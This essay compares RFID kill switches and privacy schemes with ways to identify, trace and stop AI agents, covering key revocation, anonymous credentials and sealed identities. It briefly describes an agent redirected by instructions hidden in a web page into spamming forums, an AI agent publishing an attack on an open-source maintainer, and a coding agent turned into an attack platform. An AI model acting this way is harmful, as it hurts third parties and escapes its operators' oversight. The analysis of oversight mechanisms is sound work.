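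Passwords caused practical problems too. If every tag has its own password, each till needs a secure way to get the passwords for the items customers bring to it. If a shop uses one password for all its tags, anyone who learns it can disable every tag in stock. Small shops without RFID readers could not kill any tags their suppliers had attached.

One way to keep the later uses was to put tags to "sleep" at the till and let buyers wake them at home. But if any reader could wake a tag, sleep would give no protection, so each buyer would need a password. In Juels's example, someone who buys a carton of milk has to store a password so that the fridge can read the tag, pass the password on if the milk is for a friend, and still have it if the carton leaks and has to go back to the shop. Few people would do this for everything in a shopping bag.

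Buyers also had no easy way to check that a tag was dead. The tag sent its confirmation to the shop's reader, not to the customer, and a dead tag looked the same as a live one. Even a buyer with a reader might mistake a live tag for a dead one if metal or liquid blocked the signal.

In February 2006, the cryptographer Adi Shamir announced that he and his student Yossi Oren had found a way to discover kill passwords. They pointed an antenna at a first-generation tag while sending it a kill command, and measured small changes in the signal the tag reflected. The tag used more power when it received a wrong bit, so they could work out the password bit by bit. RFID Journal's *EPC Tags Subject to Phone Attacks* (2006) reports that this took three hours in the laboratory. They believed a modified mobile phone could do it too, but they had not built one.

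A longer password gives little protection against an attacker who can test each bit separately. Moving from 8 bits to 32 multiplies the number of possible passwords by about 17 million but only quadruples that attacker's work. Juels made this point in RFID Journal's *A Reality Double-Check* (2006), correcting the journal's editor.

The attack threatened shops more than their customers, since a thief could use it to disable tags that would otherwise set off an alarm. In *Remote Power Analysis of RFID Tags*, Oren (2006) reports that it worked on tags from several major makers, but considers the kill passwords less important than what the attack implied for future tags. If those tags used encryption, the same measurements might reveal their secret keys, and preventing that would make the tags slower or more expensive.

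### The alternatives to killing

Several researchers looked for ways to protect buyers without destroying the tag. In 2005, Günter Karjoth and Paul Moskowitz of IBM proposed the "clipped tag", which lets the customer tear off part of the antenna. Tearing it reduces the tag's reading range from several metres to a few centimetres. The shop can still read the tag if the customer returns the item, and the customer can see that part of the antenna is gone.

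The blocker tag, which Juels and two colleagues proposed in 2003, exploits the way readers sort through many tags at once. In one common method, the reader queries all the tags in range for the first bit of their numbers. If some send 0 and others send 1, it queries each group separately, and continues bit by bit until it has every number. A blocker tag always sends both, so the reader behaves as if every possible tag were present. Even at 1,000 numbers a second, the reader would need about a billion billion years to work through half of all 96-bit numbers.

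A blocker that did this for all numbers would also stop a shop from counting its stock. Juels and his colleagues therefore limited it to numbers that begin with 1. Tags on unsold goods would begin with 0, and the till would change the 0 to a 1 when someone bought the item. A shop could put a blocker in each carrier bag. Nobody could then scan the contents on the way home, but the customer's fridge could read the tags once the items were out of the bag. A coat would also lose the blocker's protection when its owner took it out of the bag to wear.

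RSA Laboratories, where Juels worked, demonstrated the idea in 2004 with a mock pharmacy that gave visitors bottles of jelly beans. When a visitor scanned a bottle inside its paper bag, the screen showed the word "blocked". *RFID Blocker Tags* (Kaliski, 2004) explains that the bag carried only a "soft" blocker, an ordinary tag that signaled the software to withhold the result. This works if the pharmacy is honest, but a thief would use different software.

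Juels preferred a "privacy bit", a single bit in the tag's memory that the till switches on at sale. Readers in shops would use the ordinary read command, which tags with the bit switched on would ignore. Readers in homes would use a separate "private-read" command. A dishonest shop could use that command too, but a customer's phone could detect the broadcast. Juels proposed using spare bits in the kill command to switch the privacy bit on, so the kill command's password would protect it too.

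The industry's EPC standard has included a similar option since 2013. Its "untraceable" command hides part of a tag's data or shortens its range, as RFID Journal's *GS1 Ratifies EPC Gen2v2, Adds Security Features, More Memory* describes. An authorised reader can change the setting later, so a shop could restore a tag when a customer returns the item. How well the command protects a buyer depends on what the shop hides, because the combination of product types a person carries can be enough to recognise them.

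| Method | What readers can still get | Can the buyer see that it worked? | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill command | Nothing | No | Part of the standard; unclear how many shops use it |
| Removable label | Nothing, once the buyer throws it away | Yes | Used by Marks & Spencer, Levi's and Wal-Mart |
| Clipped tag | Everything, from a few centimetres away | Yes | A label maker was shipping samples in 2006 |
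| Blocker tag | Everything, when no blocker is nearby | No | Research; a "soft" version shown in 2004 |
| Privacy bit | Everything, with the private-read command | No | A proposal |
| Untraceable command | Whatever the shop leaves visible | No | An optional part of the standard since 2013 |

The removable label is the simplest of these methods and the only one that several large shops are known to have used. It needs no password, and customers can see what they are doing. It does not work for tags sewn into clothes or built into electronics. GS1's *EPC Gen2v2 fact sheet* lists a "non-removable" flag for such tags, and people who buy these products have to rely on the shop to send a command.

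### How services and deployers can stop an agent

Chan and colleagues describe how an identifier could help to stop an agent that malfunctions. In their scenario, which they credit to the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, an agent searches many websites for things its user might like. Something then goes wrong, perhaps by chance or because an attacker has hidden instructions in a page that the agent read. It starts posting spam in forums and overloading other sites, and the user does not notice. The response has five steps:

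1. The agent has shown the same ID to every service it uses.
2. The services notice the problem and block that ID.
3. Each service reports the ID to the deployer, which the ID names.
4. The deployer sees that the reports concern one instance and investigates it.
5. If necessary, the deployer stops the instance and tells the user.

A service can protect itself without the ID by revoking the agent's token or blocking its network address. But the agent can then cause the same trouble at another service that has no record of it. Because each service issues its own tokens, the deployer cannot use them to match complaints from different services.

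A service could also complain to the user, who can stop the agent at once. That fails if the user is careless or has dozens of agents running in the background, so Chan and colleagues see the ID as a backup. They are unsure how much damage such an agent would do, and they note that a deployer might ignore the reports.

| Action | Who can take it | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
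| Revoke the agent's token | The service that issued it | The agent's access to that service | Everything the agent does elsewhere |
| Stop the instance | The deployer, or the user | That running copy | Agents it started with other deployers |
| Remove the signing key | The deployer | Other sites' acceptance of signatures made with the key, after a delay | The agent itself, which can send unsigned requests |

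Only stopping the agent instance resembles a kill switch. Removing its signing key is closer to killing an RFID tag, because it invalidates the identifier while the agent keeps running.

### How long a removed key keeps working

Websites that use Web Bot Auth keep a copy of each deployer's key file. In the example that Meunier and Major gave in August 2026, a site may keep its copy for 24 hours. If the deployer removes a key from the file, each site continues to accept the key until its copy expires.

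Suppose that a thief steals the travel assistant's signing key, and the deployer removes it from the file at 09:05 on Monday:

| Site | Last fetched the keys | Accepts the stolen key until | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 10:00 on Sunday | 10:00 on Monday | 55 minutes |
| Airline | 09:00 on Monday | 09:00 on Tuesday | 23 hours 55 minutes |
| Car hire company | Never | Never accepts it | None |

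If the ages of the sites' copies are spread evenly over the day, half of the sites with a copy will still accept the key after 12 hours, and a quarter will after 18 hours. The deployer can't warn them through the protocol. Meunier and Major say that removing a key "is not a revocation mechanism" and that their draft does not define one.

The deployer has to publish a new key file without the stolen key. Taking the whole file offline would not help, because a site must not discard its copy just because it cannot reach the file. Otherwise, a brief fault at the deployer would invalidate all its keys everywhere. The deployer could also have set a shorter limit in advance on how long sites may use a copy before fetching the file again. With a five-minute limit, the thief could use the key for five minutes instead of a day, but a busy site would have to fetch the file up to 288 times a day.

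The delay matters much less if the agent is malfunctioning and nobody has stolen the key. If the deployer keeps the key on its own servers and signs each request for the agent, it can refuse to sign any more. The agent can then do harm only with the signatures it already has, until they expire. If the agent holds the key, the deployer has to stop the agent or wait for the copies to expire. Deployers thus have a good reason to keep keys away from their agents.

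If 10 million people use the travel assistant and share one signing key, removing that key because of one faulty instance would make everyone else's requests fail the check too. Airlines might then turn away people in the middle of a booking. Separate keys for each user would avoid this but would let sites track users by their keys. The deployer can avoid both problems by sharing one key among many users and keeping a private record of which instance sent each request.

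### Who may give the order?

An RFID tag's kill switch is protected by a password, and anyone who has the password can kill the tag. For AI agents, Chan and colleagues separate reporting from stopping. A service can report an agent and block it from its own site, but the deployer decides whether to shut the agent down.

This separation protects users from false reports. If any service could stop an agent everywhere, a shop could disable an assistant that kept finding lower prices elsewhere. An attacker could also copy an agent's ID and send spam with it to get the deployer to stop the wrong agent.

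Honest mistakes could be an even bigger problem because most agents work properly. Suppose a deployer runs a million instances, 100 of which are malfunctioning, and they all visit a site that detects 90% of the faulty ones but also wrongly reports 1 in 1,000 of the others. The site would report 90 faulty agents and about 1,000 healthy ones. If the deployer stopped every agent on the list, more than nine out of ten affected users would lose an agent that was working properly.

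Now suppose the deployer acts only when both sites report the same instance. If the sites' mistakes are independent, the deployer would stop 81 of the 100 faulty agents and about one healthy one. This is the best argument for identifiers that let a deployer match reports from different services. The benefit shrinks if the sites make the same mistakes, for example because they use the same filtering company. The sites don't need to see the same identifier, as long as the deployer can tell which instance each report concerns.

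A deployer can limit the harm from mistakes by pausing an agent before deleting it. Killing an RFID tag is permanent, and putting it to sleep instead was impractical because every buyer would have had to manage passwords. A deployer already stores the agent instance's history, so it can suspend the agent, ask the user what happened and let the agent resume if the report was wrong. A pause also preserves evidence that deleting the instance would destroy.

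Deployers may be too slow to act, especially if they would lose customers by stopping agents. In serious cases, a court or regulator could order a shutdown. The order would need an identifier for the specific instance, because an order against "the travel assistant" would stop millions of people's agents.

### What happens to unfinished work?

Killing an RFID tag doesn't interrupt a task, but stopping an agent might. Suppose the travel assistant has paid €640 for a flight and started another company's agent to find a hotel. If the deployer stops the assistant then, the user has a flight but no room. The hotel agent may also keep working and book a room when the assistant is no longer running to receive the confirmation.

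To stop an agent safely, the deployer would have to prevent new actions, check whether any payments are still in progress, contact the companies running the other agents, and tell the user what remains to be done. The links that Chan and colleagues propose between the IDs of related instances would help the deployer find the other agents, but it could only ask other deployers to shut down theirs.

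Expiring permissions are a useful safeguard because they work even if nobody finds the other agents. If the assistant gave the hotel-searching agent permission to spend money only until 11:00, hotels that check the permission will refuse its payments after then.

The EU's AI Act covers part of this problem. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. An ordinary travel assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. The article also gives the switch only to those overseers, and includes no procedure for an airline or a forum to get them to use it.

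### Agents without a deployer

After an AI agent published a post attacking the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh, he had nobody to ask to stop the agent until its operator came forward about six days later.

GitHub could also have suspended the agent's account, and the companies that supplied its models could have cut off access. But the operator used models from several companies, so losing one would not have stopped the agent. Each model company would also have needed someone to tell it which of its customers was behind the crabby-rathbun account.

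An ID would have helped only if it led to someone able and willing to act. Chan and colleagues suggest that people who run their own agents could get IDs from a free automated service, much as website owners get security certificates from Let's Encrypt. Such an ID might have given Shambaugh a way to contact the operator immediately. But only the operator could have stopped the agent, because the only kill switch was on the operator's machine.

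## Can agents be accountable without their users being tracked?

An identifier can lead to the person responsible for an agent even if most people cannot read it. A system that held agents to account without tracking their users would have to meet three conditions:

- A service can limit or refuse an agent that abuses it.
- After serious harm, an authorised body can reach the person or company responsible.
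- Nobody else can link a user's actions.

A permanent public identifier lets services block agents and lets investigators find the people responsible for them, but it also lets everyone else link a user's actions. Complete anonymity prevents this, but nobody can find the person responsible. RFID researchers worked on a similar problem, because a shop or library had to be able to recognise its own tags without strangers being able to do the same.

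### Tags that change their answers

Juels describes an early proposal by Sarma, Weis and Engels to relabel goods at the till, erasing the serial number and keeping only the product type. Inoue and Yasuura suggested putting the two on separate tags so that the customer could peel off the one with the serial number. For library books, Good and colleagues proposed writing a new random number to the tag at each loan. But observers can still identify people by the combination of product types they carry, and can track a borrower by a book's random number until the book is returned.

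A "hash-lock" hides an RFID tag's data from unauthorized readers. The tag sends them only a hash of its secret key, and releases its data to a reader that sends the key itself. But the hash never changes, so unauthorized readers can still use it like a serial number to track the tag.

In a scheme by Weis, Sarma, Rivest and Engels, the tag gives a different answer each time it is scanned. It picks a random number, hashes it together with its key, and sends the hash and the random number. A stranger who scans the tag twice sees two unrelated answers. The library has a list of every tag's key, and hashes each key with the random number until it gets the same hash.

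This search is slow when there are many tags to identify. Avoine, Dysli and Oechslin, in *Reducing Time Complexity in RFID Systems*, consider a library with 1,048,576 tags and a computer that can try about 8.4 million keys a second. To identify a book, the computer has to try half the keys on average, which takes about 62 milliseconds. That is fast enough for one book, but identifying the whole stock would take 18 hours.

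Molnar and Wagner sped up the search by arranging the keys in a tree. If the tree forks in two at each level, 20 levels are enough for the library's tags. Each branch has a key, and each tag stores the 20 keys on the path to its place in the tree. The reader tries the two keys at the top level, rules out half the tags, and continues with the next two keys. It tries at most 20 × 2 = 40 keys.

The drawback is that tags share keys. Half of all tags have the same key at the top level, so someone who opens one tag and reads its keys learns something about the others. In Avoine and colleagues' test, an attacker scans a target and later has to pick it out from two tags. At each level, there is a 1/2 chance that the stolen key fits exactly one of the two, which settles the matter. There is a 1/4 chance that it fits both, and the attacker moves down a level. If it fits neither, the attack fails. The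 chance of success is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/16 × 1/2 and so on, which comes to about 2/3. A tree with more branches at each fork is slower to search but leaks less:

| Arrangement of the keys | Most keys tried per tag | Time to identify the whole stock | Attacker's success after opening 1 other tag | After opening 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 1,048,576 | 18 hours | 0% | 0% |
| Tree with 1,024 branches at each fork | 2,048 | 2 minutes | 0.2% | 4% |
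| Tree with 2 branches at each fork | 40 | 2.5 seconds | 67% | 96% |

Ohkubo, Suzuki and Kinoshita avoided shared keys. Their tag replaces its secret with a hash of that secret after every answer, so somebody who opens the tag later can't recognise its earlier answers. Avoine and colleagues used tables calculated in advance to make identifying a tag as fast as it is with the tree. But the library can follow a tag for only a set number of readings, such as 128, before it has to update its records. Juels notes that an attacker can use this limit to work out how many times a tag has answered, which may be enough to recognise it.

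The RFID proposal closest to what agents need was Juels and Pappu's scheme for banknotes, which would encrypt each note's serial number so that only a law enforcement agency could read it. Shops and banks would re-encrypt the number from time to time, which would change what the tag sends but not the serial number itself. Strangers could then follow a note only until its next re-encryption, while the agency could still identify it. The scheme was cumbersome because it needed special readers in shops, and anyone who eavesdropped on those readers could undermine it.

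Much of this difficulty arose because the tags were too cheap to support public-key encryption. An agent runs on a computer that can easily do it, so the agent can encrypt an identity for one chosen recipient, who can read it in a single step without searching a million keys.

### Pseudonyms and short-lived keys

The easiest way to protect an agent's user is to give the agent a different pseudonym for each service, such as a hash that the deployer calculates separately for each site. Each service can then block the agent, but services cannot match their records with one another. The deployer can trace every pseudonym to an account, so the user has to trust the deployer with their name and a record of which services their agent visits.

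OAuth tokens are also specific to one service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a shortcoming because it hampers investigators, but it also protects users.

Pseudonyms do not stop someone who can easily get new ones. If a fraudster opens 1,000 accounts with the deployer, the airline sees 1,000 unrelated customers. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. To prevent it, the deployer has to make accounts hard to collect, for example by requiring a payment card for each.

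A deployer can also give each agent a signing key that expires after an hour or at the end of a task. Then even a single service can't use the key to link an agent's visits on Monday and Tuesday, and a thief can use a stolen key only briefly. But a block on a key stops working when the key expires, so an agent that the airline refuses at 10:00 can return unrecognized at 11:00. The deployer also has to keep certifying new keys, at a rate of about 2,800 a second for 10 million agents with hourly keys.

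### Counting requests without recognising the agent

An anonymous credential lets a service limit an agent's requests without recognising the agent. Privacy Pass, which dates from 2018 and is now an IETF standard, does this with single-use tokens. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes how an AI platform could use them:

1. The user logs in to the platform, which allows each user a fixed number of tokens, such as 100 an hour.
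2. The agent picks a random number for each token and disguises it.
3. An issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
4. The agent removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
5. The agent gives the number and signature to a website, which checks the signature and makes sure that it has not seen the number before.

A small example shows why the issuer cannot recognise the token later. One version of Privacy Pass uses RSA signatures, in which signing and checking both consist of raising a number to a power and keeping the remainder after a division. Suppose that the divisor is 33, the issuer's secret power is 7 and the public power is 3. The agent picks the token number 5 and the disguise 2:

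| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent disguises 5 | 5 × 2³ = 40, remainder 7 | Sends 7 to the issuer |
| The issuer signs 7 | 7⁷ = 823,543, remainder 28 | Returns 28 |
| The agent removes the disguise | 28 ÷ 2 = 14 | Has a signature on 5 |
| The website checks the signature | 14³ = 2,744, remainder 5 | Accepts the token |

The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the website saw 5 and 14. Any other valid token number could also have been disguised as 7, so the issuer's records fit every valid token equally well. Real keys use numbers about 600 digits long.

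An issuer could cheat by signing each user's tokens with a different key, which would then identify the user like a serial number. Users can detect this only if they can check that everyone sees the same key.

The airline also cannot cancel an attacker's remaining tokens. If it detects an attack, it can only refuse that request. The IETF is discussing two designs that replace the batch of tokens with one credential. With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), an agent can make a fixed number of requests that nobody can link. If it exceeds the limit, the site can link the extra requests, according to Rescorla and Barnes.

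Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card with a hidden balance. The agent proves that it has enough credit for a request. The site then deducts the amount required and issues a new credential for the rest, and the old credential stops working. If the site suspects abuse, it can deduct more or issue no new credential.

To prove that its balance is not negative, the agent uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The agent proves that it can write the hidden balance as a sum of powers of two, which is impossible for a negative number. If the balance is 12, the sum is 8 + 4, but the proof does not reveal which powers the agent used.

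Cloudflare measured how long each step takes and how much data it needs. Scaled up to 1,000 requests, the figures are:

| Method | Server time to issue | Server time to check | Data exchanged | What the site can do about an abusive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use RSA tokens | 2.7 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 0.8 MB | Wait until its tokens run out |
| ARC | 0.001 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 0.3 MB | Wait until it reaches its limit |
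| ACT | 0.0003 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 2.0 MB | Issue no new credential |

This overhead is modest. A bigger obstacle is that ARC and ACT require the issuer and the website to share a secret key. A credential from Cloudflare therefore works only on sites that use Cloudflare, although versions without a shared key are possible with more overhead. Schlesinger said in an IETF presentation, *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, that Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACT to limit AI agents' requests.

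### Who vouches for the agent?

A limit on each agent is useless if an attacker can get unlimited credentials, so somebody has to vouch for applicants. In Rescorla and Barnes's proposal, an "anchor" does this. It might check that an agent's operator is a registered company, or charge $100. The agent then proves to the airline that the anchor has vouched for it, without revealing which of the anchor's customers it is.

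The proof includes a code calculated from the anchor's endorsement, the airline's domain and the current time period. If the operator applies to the airline twice in one period, the code is the same both times, so the airline can refuse the second application. The hotel's site gets a different code, so the two sites can't match the codes to each other.

Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that the airline can limit each agent's requests and admit only agents that meet certain conditions, but cannot ban a particular agent by name or audit what it did. Patterns of abuse, such as one agent trying stolen passwords on many accounts, also become harder to spot. The design lets services limit agents without linking users' actions, but gives no authorised body a way to reach the responsible party after serious harm.

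Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) proposes a similar system for both people and agents. Any site could be an anchor if the user's relationship with it is costly to fake, such as a paid subscription to a VPN (a service that hides a user's network address). The user's browser exchanges the anchor's endorsement for a credential from a moderator, which is usually the site the user wants to visit. The moderator can extend a visitor's access after good behaviour, or withdraw it by not renewing the credential.

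An agent could carry its user's credential, so that the user would lose access if the agent misbehaved. Alternatively, the deployer could act as an anchor for its own agents. Either way, the site learns little more than whether the visitor is within its limit. It does not learn which anchor vouched for the visitor, because a list of a person's anchors could identify that person.

If users' anchors are hidden, a site has to give all newcomers the same access, in practice the level it would allow for the weakest anchor it accepts. It also cannot see which anchor is letting abusers in. Mozilla suggests solving the second problem with encrypted tallies that show how much abuse comes from each anchor's users without revealing any one user's anchor.

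### One credential per person

One person can buy ten VPN subscriptions. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which an issuer would limit to one per person. The issuer, perhaps a government, would check that each applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential. The holder could then prove to a website that a person is behind an account, using a different pseudonym on each site. Even if the issuer and the websites compared records, they could not connect the pseudonyms to each other or to the holder.

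Chan and colleagues mention such credentials as a way to show that a real person is responsible for an agent without revealing who that person is. If a user runs ten travel assistants, all ten could show the airline the same pseudonym, and the airline could apply a single limit to the group.

This is the strongest protection against fake crowds, but it also makes mistakes more serious, because someone whom a site wrongly bans cannot start again with a new account. The issuer has to check everyone's documents or biometric data, and holders can still lend or sell their credentials. PACT requires less, such as a phone number or an old email account. These do not prove that their owner has only one, but collecting thousands of them is expensive.

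### Sealed identities

Some authority must be able to undo the anonymity if anyone is to find the responsible party after serious harm. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced a tool for this, the group signature, in 1991. Each member of a group signs with a different secret key, but anyone can check all the signatures with one public key. An outsider learns only that some member signed, and cannot tell whether two signatures came from the same person. A group manager has an extra key that reveals the signer. If a deployer's users formed such a group, the airline could check a booking without learning which user's agent had made it.

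Identity escrow achieves much the same with encryption. The travel assistant encrypts its user's account number with an authority's public key and attaches the result to the booking. Each encryption uses fresh random data, so two bookings by the same user look unrelated. The assistant must also prove, in zero knowledge, that the encrypted number belongs to a real account. Otherwise a fraudster could encrypt a meaningless number, and nobody would notice until the investigation.

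A single authority that can open every record is an obvious target for thieves and political pressure. Designers can split the key to the records among several bodies, using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 42 and any two of three bodies should be able to recover it. The designer picks a line that starts at 42 when *x* = 0, such as *y* = 42 + 17*x*, and gives each body one point on it: 59 at *x* = 1, 76 at *x* = 2 and 93 at *x* = 3. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key, but lines with any starting value can pass through a single point. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

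Controlled disclosure is possible without new cryptography. Chan and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that stores users' identities and reveals one when necessary, much as internet providers give customers' details to criminal investigators. This is easier to build, but anyone who steals the intermediary's list learns every user's identity.

| Tool | What the airline learns | Who can find the user | Whom the user has to trust | Main cost |
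|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym for each service | That the same customer has returned | The deployer | The deployer | Very little |
| Short-lived key | That the deployer vouches for the visitor | The deployer, if it keeps records | The deployer | Constant certification; blocks soon lapse |
| Anonymous credential | That the visitor is within its limit | Nobody, from the credential alone | The issuer, to use the same key for everyone | Extra computing; no tracing after serious harm |
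| Personhood credential | That one real person is behind a pseudonym | Nobody, from the credential alone | The issuer, to treat applicants fairly and protect their data | Identity checks for everyone |
| Group signature or escrow | That an authority can trace the visitor | The authority, or several bodies together | Those bodies, to open records only with good reason | Secure keys and a legal process |

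### A purchase and a fraud complaint under two designs

Suppose a user's travel assistant compares prices on three airlines' sites and two hotels' sites, then buys a €640 ticket to Lisbon. A fraudster who is a customer of the same deployer uses an assistant to buy a €640 ticket with stolen card details. The fraudster resells the ticket to an unsuspecting passenger, so the name on it does not lead to the fraudster. Three weeks later, the card's owner complains to the airline.

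With a permanent public identifier, each assistant shows every site the same number, and anyone can look up its user in a register. With controlled disclosure, an assistant shows only an anonymous credential while it compares prices. When it buys something, it adds a pseudonym for that site and a sealed account number. A court and a data protection authority each hold half of the key needed to unseal the account number.

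| Stage | Permanent public identifier | Pseudonym with controlled disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The user's assistant compares prices | Five sites record the same number and can look up the user's name | Five sites each learn that a visitor is within its limit |
| It buys the ticket | The airline adds the purchase to the number's history | The airline gets the passenger's name, the payment, a pseudonym and a sealed account number |
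| Someone buys the five sites' logs | They can reconstruct the user's whole search | The logs have no identifier in common |
| The card's owner complains | The airline blocks the fraudster's number and looks up the name | The airline blocks the fraudster's pseudonym and sends the sealed number to the court with its evidence |
| Investigators look for the fraudster | They have a name within minutes | The court and the authority open one record, and the deployer provides the name, perhaps after weeks |
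| The fraudster tries other sites | Those sites can block the same number | Those sites see a different pseudonym until the deployer stops the account |

Both designs make it possible to identify the fraudster, provided that the deployer or the register checked who was opening the account. The public identifier is faster and lets other sites protect themselves sooner, but much of the delay from using a pseudonym is avoidable. The airline can report the pseudonym to the deployer on the day of the complaint, and the deployer can pause the account without telling the airline whose it is, so only the disclosure of the name has to wait for the court.

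The designs differ most in how they affect users whose agents have not drawn a complaint. Suppose 10 million users' agents each visit 100 sites a month, and 1,000 of those visits lead to a serious complaint. A public identifier makes all one billion visits linkable so that investigators can trace 1,000 of them. With controlled disclosure, the court opens at most 1,000 records.

### What can link a user anyway?

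In December 2026 Flanagan argued that services can identify software as an agent without identifying its user, but that the information they exchange to establish trust in the agent may still reveal the user. An agent's requests can also show which decisions a person is willing to delegate. Flanagan gives the example of a flight that has to suit both a medical condition and a secret job interview. A search for that flight is distinctive under any pseudonym. Flanagan suspects that deciding what information to convey will be at least as hard as building the mechanisms to convey it.

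The agent can avoid some of this disclosure by requesting all flights to Lisbon on a given day and applying the medical and time constraints itself. It must still tell the airline about anything the airline has to arrange, such as a wheelchair.

The airline and the hotel can still match their records if the assistant pays both with the same card number. Using a different virtual card number for each company prevents this, but the bank sees both purchases.

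Timing can link an anonymous token to the user whose agent collected it. Suppose a deployer has 1,000 users, and each user's agent collects tokens once a day and spends one within ten seconds. On average, only 0.12 other agents will have collected tokens in the same ten seconds, so a site and an issuer that compare the times they recorded can usually tell whose token it was. With 10 million users, about 1,200 other agents would have done so. Agents of small deployers can protect their users by collecting tokens well in advance.

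Rescorla and Barnes also acknowledge that network addresses and fingerprinting may still identify an agent. Juels warned of a similar weakness in RFID, where tiny manufacturing differences might give each tag a "radio fingerprint" that would defeat even the best cryptographic protocol.

Anonymous credentials are still useful because they avoid giving sites a shared identifier, which would let any two of them link a user with certainty and almost no effort. Without that identifier, sites have to collect more data and make inferences that are sometimes wrong. But a promise that visits are "unlinkable" applies only to the credential, not to everything else the agent sends.

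### Who may open a sealed record?

Once a way to look people up exists, others want to use it for new purposes. Police forces used printers' tracking dots to investigate more than forged banknotes, and a court used a motorway toll tag's records in a divorce. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request an agent user's identity and under what conditions. They warn that even the threat of losing anonymity can discourage whistleblowers. An employee whose agent sends documents to a journalist has to trust today's courts, and whoever controls the key in ten years, to protect their identity.

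Splitting the key among several bodies protects against one that is corrupt or careless, but not against a new law that orders all of them to cooperate. Publishing the number of records opened, and telling people afterwards if theirs were opened, would at least make any expansion of access visible.

Deleting keys gives stronger protection because it does not depend on anyone's future restraint. For a related problem in RFID, Molnar, Soppera and Wagner designed a scheme that lets a reader recognise a tag for a limited time, so someone who breaks into the reader gets only the access it had been given, not permanent access to every tag. An escrow system could similarly use a new key each month and destroy each key after a year. A later government could not then open the older records, but investigators could not open them either if a fraud came to light after 13 months.

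The system can also hold fewer sealed identities. Chan and colleagues accept that binding agents to legal identities may not suit every use. An agent that only reads public web pages has little need for a sealed identity.

### Who can't get a credential?

Some credentials depend on owning an approved device. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, prove to a website that a visitor is using such a device without linking the visitor's requests. Mozilla objects that if many sites required them, people would need expensive hardware from a few manufacturers to use the web. In 2023, Google abandoned a more restrictive plan that would have let websites accept only approved browsers, making it nearly impossible to introduce a new one.

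Mozilla proposes accepting many kinds of anchor, so that someone without an approved phone could use a subscription or an email account. People with no accepted anchor could still solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell humans from programs, or open an account with the site. But Mozilla reports that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people, which makes them a weak fallback. If a site dropped CAPTCHAs to keep bots out, people with no accepted anchor would have to open an account.

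Having many anchors also conflicts with convenience. Rescorla and Barnes point out that agents can use the web most easily if a few credentials work almost everywhere, which is simplest with few anchors. Those few would become gatekeepers, able to shut a new agent company out of much of the web by refusing to vouch for it. Mozilla leaves the choice of anchors to each site, so no single company decides for all of them. But it also expects sites to be cautious about new anchors they know little about, and cautious sites may all end up trusting the same few companies.

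## What if an agent carries no identifier, or a false one?

An ordinary RFID tag answers every reader that queries it, and the person carrying the tag usually has no say. The largest difference with agents is that an agent's operator chooses whether it identifies itself. Blocking a tag takes effort, such as wrapping it in foil, whereas an agent does not identify itself until someone sets it up to sign its requests. A website that checks signatures therefore recognises mainly the agents whose operators want to be recognised. Meunier and Major accepted this limit in their August 2026 draft of Web Bot Auth, advising anyone who does not want an agent to identify itself to choose another protocol.

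### Three ways to go without an identifier

Some people run agents on open-weight models, which anyone can download. No deployer issues these agents IDs, keeps their logs or can stop them. When an agent attacked the matplotlib maintainer, the companies whose models powered it at least held parts of the record, but with a downloaded model there may be no such record. Investigators also can't assume that dangerous work will require a company's model. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that open models could soon match the hacking abilities of specialised models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

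Other agents run on access to a company's model that a reseller has sold without permission. The model company can see the requests but can trace them only to the reseller's account. Identifying the customer requires the reseller's own records, which an illegal business has little reason to keep.

An agent can also work through a person's account, so that the website's records name only the account holder. If a thief has taken over the account, the records name the victim.

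None of this proves bad intent. People run models at home to keep their affairs private, and they lend agents their passwords because many sites offer no other way to give an agent access.

### Which attacks could identifiers have helped to trace?

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. Its report, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct a model through an attack. Security teams built these programs to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes NCSC officials as writing that attackers combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

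How much an identifier could add depends on where the attacker's model runs:

| Source of the model | Who holds records, besides the target | What an agent identifier could add |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded, on the attacker's own machine | The internet provider | Nothing, unless the attacker chose to send one |
| Downloaded, on a rented server | The hosting company | Nothing, for the same reason |
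| Illegal reseller | The model company, under the reseller's account | A way to separate the reseller's customers, if the reseller cooperated |
| The attacker's own account with a deployer | The deployer | A quick match between the attack and the account |

Identifiers would clearly help only in the last case, which does occur. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes a state-sponsored group that turned Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, into an autonomous attack platform. But Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose other models for that reason. Identifiers would therefore tend to catch the less careful attackers.

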